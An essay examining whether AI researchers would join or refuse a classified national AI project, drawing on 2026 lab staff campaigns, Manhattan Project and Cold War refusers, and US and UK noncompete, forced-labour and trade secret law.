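By autumn the most visible staff campaigns were about safety and regulation. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees at OpenAI say they pushed the company toward supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. The company's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity, since pay for the most sought-after has reached hundreds of millions of dollars. She also quotes a source close to the administration who complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

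When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said OpenAI and Anthropic were racing toward systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. His resignation also had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed.

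OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, confirmed on October 1, concerned the company's own secrets rather than government ones. The three had allegedly given confidential material to an outside AI safety organization, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. OpenAI had fired two others over alleged leaks in 2024. One of them, Aschenbrenner, later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers. A classified project could have the same problem with people who joined willingly and then came to believe that outsiders needed to know about a danger.

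Curi mentions one military matter, that Anthropic researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon after the clash early in the year. She does not say what they objected to or how many were involved.

Researchers can oppose military use of AI and still want the government involved. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, asked the US government to help them prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). More people signed this statement than any of the 2026 letters about military work, though it drew on more companies. Some signatories might join a national project that promised to slow down and test its systems, but their statement does not say whether they would accept clearances and secrecy in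 return.

### Why the numbers could mislead

The small number of resignations may understate how many people would refuse. Some scientists faced a secret weapons program in the nuclear era, but no AI researcher has yet been ordered to work in one. A Google engineer who stayed after April kept the same desk, colleagues and freedom to change jobs. Google also never announced the contract internally, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff did not know about it. Resigning on principle was also of limited use when most of the industry had accepted similar terms. Open protest carries risks that signing a letter may not. Google dismissed staff in April 2024 over protests about its work with Israel (Fortune, 2024).

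The letters, on the other hand, probably overstate it. Signing takes a minute, and a signature does not always mean full agreement. Turner signed the April letter even though he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit. Most signers of the joint letter may have had no objection to secret work that avoided surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some of the anger was also about one administration. Turner's campaign began with a protest against Google's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers killed two people in January. Under a different president, or after an attack on the United States, the same researchers might answer differently.

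The votes in the 2026 disputes are poor substitutes for a survey. The 98% vote at DeepMind covered union members, who had already chosen to join, and no one polled the roughly 1,000 London staff the union hoped to represent. At a February conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, attendees voted almost unanimously by show of hands for a statement backing Anthropic's right to do business. According to Turner, the association promised a proper poll of its members and then dropped it. Even that poll would have covered Anthropic's treatment, not members' own willingness to do classified work.

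### Evidence that would settle it

An anonymous survey of everyone doing research at the leading labs would help show how many would refuse, provided that it described the job in more detail than "Would you work for the military?" Respondents would need to know whether they would have to move, hand over their phones and stop publishing, whether the work was defensive, and where else they could go. Researchers with rare skills would have to be counted separately, because their refusals would harm a project more. Repeating the survey after a frightening demonstration of AI would test Aschenbrenner's prediction that such events change people's minds.

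Researchers' actual choices would be better evidence still. If a lab set up a team that required clearances, it could count how many of the researchers it invited said no, and how many of those later left. If researchers had a right to refuse projects, like the one DeepMind's union wants, the lab could make a similar count without anyone being forced to resign. Outsiders could start with the letters, since many signers gave their names. They could follow the signers' careers for a few years and see whether they left more often than colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign.

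## Scientists who refused or quit secret weapons programs

The nearest precedent for a classified national AI project is the Manhattan Project, which the United States ran with British and Canadian help. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Unlike the Google and OpenAI staff who protested in 2026, the physicists of the 1940s had to decide whether to do secret weapons work themselves, and most agreed to. The few who refused or quit did so for a variety of reasons, and their governments treated them very differently.

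### Joseph Rotblat

Rotblat was a Polish physicist at the University of Liverpool who joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944. The idea of a bomb had troubled him since 1939. His professor in Warsaw said he would not work on one himself but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience, Rotblat recalled in 1989 (Nuclear Museum, *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*). Germany's conquest of Poland persuaded Rotblat to work on one. He reasoned that if Hitler might get a bomb, the Allies needed one to deter him from using it.

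That reason weakened at Los Alamos. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies, according to *Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded to Rotblat's decision to leave with a thick dossier. His agents alleged that Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. They had watched him visit a woman in Santa Fe, which broke a security rule, although James Chadwick, the head of the British team, had given him permission. Rotblat easily disproved the dates in the reports. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why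 he was leaving. Officials threatened to arrest him if he did, according to The New York Review of Books, whose writer exchanged e-mails with Rotblat until days before his death in 2005. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve 1944 and went back to Liverpool, where Chadwick was glad to have him. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) says Chadwick wrote that Rotblat knew more about the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, than anyone else in England, and that he had "a mass of information" about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago. Chadwick also wanted him to collate the nuclear data that other British scientists were bringing home. So Rotblat left the bomb project but stayed in his field, and his employer benefited from what he had learned on the project.

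He later chose to leave nuclear physics. After Hiroshima he decided to use his training for medicine, and in 1950 he became a professor at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. Chadwick tried to keep him by warning that the move would prevent his election to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which did not elect him until he was 86.

Joseph Rotblat's departure does not seem to have slowed the work at Los Alamos. He had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, which was one of many measurements made there, and the laboratory tested the first bomb less than seven months after he sailed for Britain.

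### Was Rotblat the only one?

Writers often call Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. In *Retrospective*, a tribute published after Rotblat's death, Holdren says Rotblat was the only one to do so once it became clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) calls him the only scientist who walked out at all.

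Edward Condon, whom J. Robert Oppenheimer had recruited as assistant director of Los Alamos, resigned within six weeks in 1943 after clashing with General Leslie Groves over security. He spent the rest of the war advising on uranium separation in Berkeley, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Edward Condon*. Gregory Breit, who led research on fast neutrons, had resigned in May 1942, partly because he thought security at the atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory was too lax, as *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts. Oppenheimer took over his role.

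Rotblat was probably the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project over the bomb's purpose, but nobody can prove it. Officials ordered him to hide his reason, and they would presumably have asked the same of anyone else who left for that reason. The records could therefore attribute another such departure to family troubles.

Brown describes the circumstances of Rotblat's departure as "far more complicated" than the 1985 essay suggests, "but no less noble". Rotblat wrote that a box holding all his documents vanished on the train to New York, yet an archive in Cambridge now has many of his Los Alamos papers. The New York Review of Books connects his decision to evidence that American intelligence found in Strasbourg, but in 1989 he was certain that Chadwick had given him the news in October 1944, before that discovery. The cover story was partly true, because he did not know what had happened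 to his wife, who did not survive the war.

These discrepancies concern dates and details more than motive. Rotblat is most safely described as the only scientist known to have quit the project because the German threat had gone. That description leaves out people who never joined, including the physicist Max Born, whom Marnham lists as a refuser alongside Lise Meitner in *Shadow of the Bomb*.

### Meitner, Rasetti and Rabi

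Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained nuclear fission in early 1939, months after she fled Nazi Germany. Her professional standing in Sweden was poor, according to Sime's *Lise Meitner and the Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1998), so an invitation to Los Alamos in 1943 offered her far better working conditions. The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates the invitation to 1942. Meitner refused, saying, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", according to the Nuclear Museum. Sweden was neutral, and the Allied governments could not compel her to come. She stayed in Stockholm until 1960, then moved to Cambridge. The project already had what it most needed from her, because she and Frisch had published their explanation and Frisch went to Los Alamos.

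Franco Rasetti, one of Enrico Fermi's closest collaborators in Rome, was teaching at Laval University in Quebec when British scientists who had moved to Montreal to work on the military use of nuclear energy offered him a post. uniFOKUS's *A nuclear explosion in the soul* dates the offer to September 1942 and describes the post as prominent and very well paid. Physics Today's *Franco Rasetti* dates it to early 1943. Rasetti refused because he objected to using science for destruction and disliked large, controlled enterprises.

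As an Italian in wartime Canada, Rasetti was an "enemy alien", so refusing was riskier for him than for Meitner, but he kept his post. He did research on cosmic rays and founded Laval's first physics department, according to an oral history at Caltech. In 1947 he moved to Johns Hopkins University, and he gradually turned to fossils and botany, which suited his preference for mastering a subject alone. The Montreal group continued without him and had its first reactor running by September 1945.

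Isidor Rabi refused only in part to join the Manhattan Project. Oppenheimer wanted him at Los Alamos in early 1943, but Rabi was developing radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and thought radar mattered more to winning the war. He also told Oppenheimer that he did not want three centuries of physics to culminate in a weapon of mass destruction. He objected as well to the Army's plan for a military laboratory with the scientists as commissioned officers, which he and his colleague Robert Bacher thought would be bad for research. To win them over, Groves and the science administrator James Conant put in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

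Bacher joined the project but promised to resign the moment the Army took over, which it never did. According to Atomic Archive, Rabi stayed with radar and became a valued consultant to Los Alamos. The government did not hold his refusal against him. The project lost a full-time physicist, but his and Bacher's objections gave it a civilian structure that other scientists found easier to accept.

### Wiener and Bethe after the war

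Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked during World War II on predicting the flight of aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit them. After the war, a Boeing scientist working on guided missiles asked him for a wartime report. Wiener refused, and in January 1947 he published his letter in The Atlantic Monthly under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He argued that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had handed unlimited power to the people they trusted least with it, and said he would publish nothing more that militarists could use to do damage.

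Norbert Wiener was legally free to refuse Boeing's request for a report. The FBI kept a file on him, but he stayed at MIT and published *Cybernetics*, his best-known book, in 1948. His refusal had little effect on weapons research, because the military already had his wartime work and MIT remained one of its largest academic contractors. Unlike the other refusers, who withheld their labor, Wiener withheld knowledge, and he could withhold only what he had not already written down for the government.

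Hans Bethe's refusal came closer to hurting a program. He had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war and then returned to Cornell. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller asked him to help build a hydrogen bomb. Bethe was tempted, but declined after his friend Victor Weisskopf helped persuade him that a war fought with such weapons, even if America won it, would not leave a world worth preserving. Oppenheimer's committee of scientific advisers opposed a crash program that October, and two of its members, Rabi and Fermi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". President Truman ordered the work to continue anyway in January 1950.

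Bethe argued against the hydrogen bomb in Scientific American, and the government had the magazine destroy the first printing on secrecy grounds. But he kept his clearance and went on advising Los Alamos about other weapons. After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, he began to help with the hydrogen bomb, hoping in part to show that nobody could build one. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design. Bethe concluded that the Soviets could find it too, and he spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos preparing for the test that November. He later said he still felt he had done the wrong thing.

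Teller complained that opposition from Oppenheimer's circle had kept good physicists away and slowed the hydrogen bomb program. Bethe replied that the program had lacked a workable idea, because calculations in 1950 had shown that Teller's original design would fail. Bethe's argument is stronger, since extra staff could not have made a bad design work. But Teller may have been partly right, because more theorists might have found the good design sooner.

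When the government suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in 1953, one of its charges was that he had persuaded other outstanding scientists not to work on the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance in 1954 but left that charge out of its final reasons. It never punished Bethe for refusing to work on the bomb. Refusing seems to have been safer than appearing to organize other people's refusals.

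### Kapitsa in the Soviet Union

Pyotr Kapitsa worked in Cambridge for thirteen years, until 1934, when the Soviet authorities refused to let him return there after a visit home. They bought his laboratory equipment from Cambridge and built him an institute in Moscow. In August 1945 Stalin appointed him to the committee in charge of the Soviet atomic bomb project, under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police.

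Kapitsa asked to be released from the project that autumn. He complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score, and argued that Soviet scientists should look for a cheaper path than copying the American design. His letters concern bad management and the low standing of scientists, and he had no evident objection to a Soviet bomb, although some Western accounts described him as a conscientious objector.

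Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee in December 1945. In August 1946 the state also took away his institute, officially because of his methods for producing oxygen. Kapitsa withdrew to his dacha outside Moscow and set up a laboratory in the outbuildings, where his sons helped him. He studied thin films of flowing liquid and, later, powerful microwaves. His fame probably protected him from harsher punishment, and Stalin is supposed to have told Beria not to touch him. He got the institute back in 1955, after Stalin had died and the new leaders had executed Beria. In 1978 he won a Nobel Prize, mainly for work he had done before the war.

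The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos, and Kapitsa's absence does not seem to have delayed it much. His old institute did bomb work under a new director. Lev Landau, the leading theorist there, had been imprisoned under Stalin before the war. He did calculations for the weapons program and quit after Stalin died. His case counts against jhallard's argument that a government cannot get useful work out of researchers who do not want to give it. Landau did useful work out of fear, though only as much as he had to, and no American government could frighten its scientists in the same way.

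### How many refused, and what changed their minds

Refusals were rare. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, but most of them built or ran plants without knowing what the plants were for. Refusals should therefore be compared with the number of scientists who knew, probably a few thousand. Historians usually name fewer than ten refusers. Many more probably declined quietly, since nobody would have recorded a graduate student who ignored a recruiter's letter, but even ten times as many would be a small minority.

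Many of these scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but they stayed after that fear ended. When Rotblat asked colleagues why, the most common answer was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the theory was right before debating how to use the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He believed that most had no moral scruples about the work and were happy to let others decide how to use it.

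The pace of the work also mattered. Richard Feynman admitted late in life that in the race against time at Los Alamos, he had forgotten to think about why he had joined, according to CERN Courier. Scientists at the Chicago laboratory, which had solved its main problems earlier, had time to discuss the consequences and tried to warn policymakers.

Bethe's change of mind fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that a frightening event will persuade reluctant AI researchers to join a national project. If Rotblat's colleagues are a guide, most researchers who joined in an emergency would stay after it had passed. The project could then keep most of its staff even if its purpose changed, provided that the change was gradual and the work stayed interesting.

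Open university science made it much easier to refuse. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists came from universities, and the refusers had academic posts to keep or return to. Fission research, their own field, was already becoming secret. In 1940, American physicists began withholding important fission papers before the government asked them to, and the journals cooperated. But Rasetti could still publish on cosmic rays, and Rotblat on the medical uses of radiation. Refusing was harder on Meitner, whose position in Stockholm was already weak.

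Universities were a less secure refuge by the early 1950s. Many American universities fired and blacklisted academics who would not cooperate with anticommunist investigations, according to Physics Today's *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*. Scientists who openly challenged Cold War policy could also lose grants for unclassified research or the right to travel abroad. These scientists were punished for dissent, though, and a physicist who declined weapons work without publicly opposing it could usually continue his career.

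### How far the comparison holds for AI

An AI researcher who refused would find it harder to change subjects than these physicists did. Rasetti could study cosmic rays on a small university's budget, and Kapitsa did physics in his outbuildings, but training frontier models takes compute that only a few companies can afford. Secrecy could also cover much more of the field. The law that grew out of the bomb project restricted nuclear information, which left physicists many other branches to work in. If the government classified general methods for training AI models, most of what a refuser knew how to do might become secret.

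Rotblat's later career suggests that a scientist who leaves a secret program could still contribute from public evidence. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust, he met a Japanese scientist who had analyzed the dust. From that analysis, he worked out that much of the explosion's energy came from fission, and he published his conclusion despite official opposition. The British government worried that the Americans would see it as another security breach by a former Manhattan Project physicist, though Rotblat had used no inside knowledge. AI researchers who left and then drew correct conclusions about secret systems could expect similar suspicion.

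The physicists could also return to the universities the government had borrowed them from, whereas an AI researcher's employer might itself become the project. The researcher's alternatives would then depend on how many labs the government left outside the project. Rabi could turn down the bomb and still help win the war through radar, and a researcher who wanted to defend American computer networks but not build weapons would need a similar option.

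None of these refusals clearly delayed a bomb, which counts against the view that departures would defeat an AI project. But the wartime programs had published physics to build on and many people who could replace anyone who left. The hydrogen bomb is a better test of jhallard's argument, because that program was stuck until someone had the right idea, and it was the only one in which officials seriously blamed refusal for delay. If progress at a frontier lab depends as much on a few people's judgment as jhallard says, the lab is probably more like the hydrogen bomb program than like Los Alamos in 1944.

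Rabi and Bacher got more from the government than anyone who quit. They set their conditions while Oppenheimer was still recruiting, and Groves put the promise in writing because he needed them. Rotblat, who objected after he joined, could not tell his friends why he was leaving.

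## Noncompete agreements and the limits on compelling people to work

Officials at Los Alamos watched Rotblat and threatened him, but they let him return to his old job in Liverpool. Today, how soon a researcher could move from one frontier lab to another depends mostly on where they work. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, is the easiest place to leave from, while Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, can be one of the slowest.

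### California's ban

Section 16600 of California's *Business and Professions Code* (2024) voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. The rule dates from 1872, according to the law firm WSGR. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected employers' longstanding argument that the rule allowed narrow noncompetes, and held that every employee noncompete is void unless it fits an exception in the statute. The case concerned a Los Angeles tax manager who had to sign an 18-month restriction to get his job. The court also held that an employer who uses an unenforceable noncompete may be liable for interfering with the former employee's prospects, according to Proskauer, another law firm.

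In 2024 California wrote the *Edwards* rule into the statute and added section 16600.5. A noncompete that is void in California is now unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer that signs or tries to enforce one commits a civil violation. Current, former and prospective employees can sue for damages or a court order, and recover their legal fees if they win.

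The ban still lets employers forbid staff to compete while they are employed and enforce clauses that protect trade secrets, WSGR notes. The statute also allows noncompetes when someone sells a business or leaves a partnership or limited liability company, so a researcher whose startup a lab bought may have signed a valid one.

California's sale-of-business exception to its ban on noncompetes could matter in a nationalization. If the government bought a lab outright, employees who sold all their shares to the government could lawfully agree not to compete with it. California courts check that such a sale is genuine. In 1984 an appeals court threw out a noncompete because a medical group had made a doctor buy stock mainly to bind him. Even in a genuine sale, a noncompete would bind only researchers who agreed to it.

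### Contracts signed outside California

Section 16600.5 is much less certain to protect people who signed their contracts outside California. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, worked mainly in New Jersey, New York and Massachusetts, then moved to California to join a competitor. He sued in California to void his noncompete, and DraftKings sued in Massachusetts to enforce it. In *DraftKings Inc. v. Hermalyn* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order against him. It found that California did not have a "materially greater interest" than Massachusetts, according to Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* (2025).

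Federal judges in California have also read the new section narrowly. *California's Noncompete Ban Getting Sidestepped in Court Rulings* (Smith, Mufson and DiGennaro, 2025) describes a case in which the judge refused to help a Nevada employee of a Maryland company. The man had not lived or worked in California for several years, though he pointed out that he served California clients and that the company's website listed him as based there. Another judge sent a Tennessee worker's case to Tennessee, although his employer was a California company.

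Other courts have applied California law more broadly. In February 2026, a federal court in California voided a former chief executive's noncompete even though the contract specified Delaware law, according to Bloomberg Law (2026). *Liability Knows No Borders* (2026) reports that in June a North Carolina court held a biotechnology company liable under section 16600.5 for trying to enforce restrictions on a co-founder. That case was easier than Hermalyn's because the company's own contract specified California law.

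The outcome of a noncompete dispute depends heavily on which court hears it. Redmond and Gressel (2024), in *Calif. Out-Of-State Noncompete Ban Faces Several Hurdles*, explain that federal courts usually honor a clause that names another state's courts. A California law lets employees cancel such a clause if they had no lawyer when they signed, but so far courts have applied it only to people who already lived and worked in California at the time. A researcher hired in San Francisco without a lawyer can therefore cancel the clause, while one who transferred from a New York office on an old contract might not be able to. Employers also argue that California's section 16600.5 is unconstitutional because it regulates business outside the state.

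### Where employers can still make people wait

A national ban would have removed these differences. In May 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule against nearly all noncompetes, but a Texas court blocked it that August, before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025 and removed the rule from the federal code on February 12, 2026. The courts had found that the rule exceeded the agency's powers and was arbitrary, according to Orrick (2026). The agency now pursues individual employers instead.

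States therefore still decide whether to enforce noncompetes. Massachusetts generally limits them to a year and requires the employer to offer garden leave pay or another agreed benefit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *First Circuit Denies Extraterritorial Effect of California Noncompete Law* (2024). Florida's 2025 CHOICE Act makes the state's law more favorable to employers. It allows noncompetes of up to four years, or garden leave of the same length at base salary, for people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. Judges must normally order an employee who breaks a qualifying agreement to stop. Nearly every frontier researcher would earn enough to qualify, so a national project in Florida could restrict where its staff work next far more than one in San Francisco could.

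In Britain a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable, and courts accept terms longer than 12 months only in exceptional cases. But many employees obey clauses that a court might reject, because the loser of a lawsuit generally pays the winner's costs. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), about five million employees have such clauses, which typically last six months.

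Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that some Google DeepMind staff in London had six-month noncompetes and some senior researchers had year-long ones, with pay during that time. The pay makes the wait easier and probably makes the clause easier to defend in court, but it does not make up for a year away from such a fast-moving field.

On October 9, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation so that noncompetes would no longer stop promising startups from hiring. The speech did not specify the law's scope or timetable (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*), and financial firms have lobbied against a complete ban. The Budget later that month added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. In 2023 the previous government announced a three-month cap on noncompetes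 but never passed it.

The British competition regulator, the CMA, favors banning noncompetes below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it, so DeepMind's highly paid researchers would probably get only the time limit. Employers could respond by lengthening notice periods and keeping people at home on full pay, as Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*. Some finance and technology companies already require up to 18 months' notice, according to Lyon (2026) in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses*.

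### Whether Washington could override California

Congress almost certainly could pass a statute restricting AI researchers from joining competitors, because it can regulate interstate commerce and federal law overrides conflicting state law. The courts that stopped the FTC's rule banning noncompetes held that the agency had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, which would not prevent Congress from legislating. A statute would have to specify whom it covered, how long they must wait before taking a competing job and whether anyone would pay them during that time. It would also have to impose the restriction directly or make labs add it to their contracts, because California employees have no valid noncompetes to enforce. The bill would be public while Congress debated it, so some researchers might resign before it passed.

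Contract terms would be a weaker tool. The Pentagon could require every lab doing classified work to put noncompetes in its employment contracts, but a lab that complied in California would risk lawsuits under section 16600.5. The lab could argue that federal interests displace state law. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which shielded a military contractor from liability for a helicopter's design. No court has extended that reasoning to noncompetes, so a careful company would want a statute first.

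The government could avoid California's noncompete ban by putting the project in another state. Harris and Harris already want an isolated site for security reasons, and a researcher who signed a contract there and later moved back to California would be in much the same position as Hermalyn. Federal land inside California would help less. Where federal jurisdiction is exclusive, the state law in force when the state ceded its authority generally still applies. On a site ceded after 1872, the old ban would still apply, but probably not the 2024 right to sue.

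Officials could also grant clearances only to people who promised to stay for several years. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court told judges to leave such decisions largely to the executive. The president could probably impose the condition by executive order. Enforcing it would be harder, because someone who has quit no longer needs the clearance. The government would have to rely on money, as it does with recruitment bonuses, which federal employees must partly repay if they leave before completing an agreed period of service. California has restricted similar repayment terms in private employment contracts since January 2026.

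None of this would affect a researcher who refused to join and never applied. Aschenbrenner's remark that the core team might go on the military payroll matters more than he suggests, because the armed forces are the only American employer that can refuse a resignation. But researchers would have to enlist first, unless Congress drafted them.

### Why a court would not order anyone to work

The Defense Production Act excludes "contracts of employment" from the president's power to prioritize defense orders. An order could therefore require Anthropic to deliver a model, but could not require its researchers to build it. A researcher who left to work as a consultant might be less clearly protected, since a contract for independent services is not an employment contract. Any attempt to force that person to perform would still face constitutional limits.

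The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and "involuntary servitude", except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which a worker who took an advance and then quit could be presumed guilty of fraud. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), it struck down a similar Florida law and described the right to change employers as workers' main defense against bad conditions. Both cases arose from the exploitation of poor farm laborers, but their reasoning does not depend on how much a worker earns, so a criminal penalty for leaving an AI lab would face the same objection.

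Subtler pressure is harder to challenge. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Court limited involuntary servitude under federal criminal law to work compelled by physical or legal force, or the threat of it. Losing shares or a bonus would not count. The Court suggested that threatening an immigrant with deportation might count, which could matter if officials used visas to keep foreign researchers at work, as jhallard fears. That reasoning would be much harder to apply if officials slowed visa renewals for everyone at an uncooperative company.

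Courts also refuse to make people carry out employment contracts they have broken. An English court set the pattern in *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), when it forbade the opera singer Johanna Wagner to perform at a competing theater but would not order her to sing at the one she had left. California courts likewise cannot order personal service, but they can stop someone with special skills from working for others during a written fixed-term contract if the pay meets a legal minimum. Another statute limits enforcement of such contracts to seven years.

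Lab employees in California can usually quit at any time, so courts could rarely bar them from working elsewhere afterward. That would change if a national project hired researchers on five-year contracts. A star researcher who left after two years might be barred from working for another employer for the remaining three. This is the closest thing to an enforceable service commitment that California law offers, although the employer would still get no work from the researcher during those years.

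### Job controls in World War II

The nearest American precedent for restricting job changes dates from 1943, when war industries were short of labor and workers kept moving to better-paid jobs. The War Manpower Commission required workers in essential industries to get a "statement of availability" from their employer or the federal employment service before another employer could hire them. Workers could get one if, for example, their employer was not making full use of their skills. Those who left without one generally had to wait up to 60 days before being hired elsewhere.

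The rule restricted hiring by employers, so a worker who quit and went home did not break it, although a man of draft age might lose his deferment. The government ended the controls in 1945, and the wartime laws behind them have since lapsed, so a president would need a new statute to bring them back.

In January 1944 President Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law that would let the government assign civilians to war work, as Britain already did. Unions and business groups both opposed it. In early 1945 the House passed a weaker bill aimed at men aged 18 to 45, but the Senate rejected the final version that April, while American troops were still fighting in Germany and the Pacific. In 1946 President Truman asked for power to draft striking railroad workers. The House approved it 306 to 13, but the Senate dropped the idea after the strike ended.

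The draft supplied workers for the atomic bomb project. The Army put soldiers with scientific training into a Special Engineer Detachment and sent hundreds of them to Los Alamos. The Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that military conscription is not involuntary servitude, so drafting researchers would be easier to defend constitutionally than ordering civilians to work. But Congress would have to restore the power to induct people, which lapsed in 1973. It would also have to pass a law allowing a draft based on researchers' skills, because normally only men aged 18 to 25 must register, which leaves out most senior researchers. The Selective Service System already has a standby plan for drafting doctors and nurses by skill.

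### Two researchers who resign on the same day

Suppose a San Francisco researcher and a London colleague both resign to join competing labs. Neither has done classified work. The San Francisco researcher has an ordinary California contract with no fixed term. The London colleague has to give three months' notice, which the employer lets them spend at home on full pay (garden leave), and then has a noncompete of six or twelve months. Some British contracts subtract garden leave from the noncompete.

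| Researcher | Contract terms | Earliest start at a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | No noncompete | January 5, 2027 |
| London | Six months, garden leave subtracted | July 4, 2027 |
| London | Six months, nothing subtracted | October 4, 2027 |
| London | Twelve months, garden leave subtracted | January 4, 2028 |
| London | Twelve months, nothing subtracted | April 4, 2028 |

The San Francisco date assumes that no judge delays the move to protect the old employer's trade secrets. The London dates assume that the noncompete is reasonable or that the researcher obeys it anyway. If the London colleague went to a university instead, they could probably start on April 4, 2027, when their notice period ended, because most noncompetes cover only competitors. The American wartime job controls of 1943 would have held the San Francisco researcher until early March at the latest, which is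 a shorter wait than DeepMind's reported terms impose.

Moving to California might shorten the London colleague's wait. Section 16600.5 covers contracts signed abroad, and one federal judge has suggested that it applies when the employer is based in California, as DeepMind's parent company is. But an English court could still enforce the contract against someone with a home or savings in Britain, and no reported case has settled the question for a DeepMind researcher.

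## Trade secret law and departing researchers

California voids noncompetes, so labs there rely heavily on trade secret law, which mostly limits what information departing researchers may use and only occasionally limits where they may work.

### Where skill ends and a secret begins

The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a trade secret as business, scientific or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also be valuable because competitors don't know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. The definition covers information "whether or how stored", so a formula that exists only in someone's memory can qualify. A frontier lab's secrets might include the mix of training data for an unreleased model or the settings of a large training run. The model law behind most state statutes also covers negative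 results, because knowing that an expensive approach fails saves a rival from trying it.

Someone misappropriates a trade secret by getting it through improper means, such as theft or bribery, or by using or disclosing it in breach of a duty of confidence. Lab employees normally accept that duty when they are hired. A researcher who described an unpublished training method to a new employer could therefore break the law without copying a file. Working out the same method independently is legal, but someone who already knew the method would have trouble proving they had done so.

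Employees may keep their general skill. Knowing how to diagnose an unstable training run is skill, while knowing the particular fix that one lab found and never published is probably a secret. Much of what a senior researcher knows lies between the two. A lab must describe a secret precisely enough for a court to distinguish it from ordinary expertise. If jhallard is right that staff struggle to explain why training runs succeed, a lab would also struggle to claim their judgment about training runs as its property, so the know-how that is hardest to replace may be the least protected.

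### The manager who knew too much

An employer usually has to show that a former employee took, used or threatened to use a trade secret. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, it can instead argue that the person could not do the new job without using its secrets.

The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business, which had more than $500 million in annual revenue. In November 1994 he accepted a senior post at Quaker, whose sports drink Gatorade competed with PepsiCo's All Sport. PepsiCo argued that he knew its prices and marketing plans for 1995 and could not help relying on them when he planned Quaker's sales. It did not accuse him of taking documents. The trial judge barred him from the post through May 1995, about five and a half months, and permanently barred him from disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. A federal appeals court in Chicago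 upheld the order, comparing PepsiCo to a coach whose player had joined the opposing team "playbook in hand".

The judges said that taking a similar job at a competitor was not enough by itself. They also relied on the trial judge's finding that Redmond could not be trusted, because he had told his bosses he was still weighing an offer he had already accepted. A researcher who knew the detailed plan for a lab's next model would be in a position much like Redmond's, but one who was just very good at training models would not.

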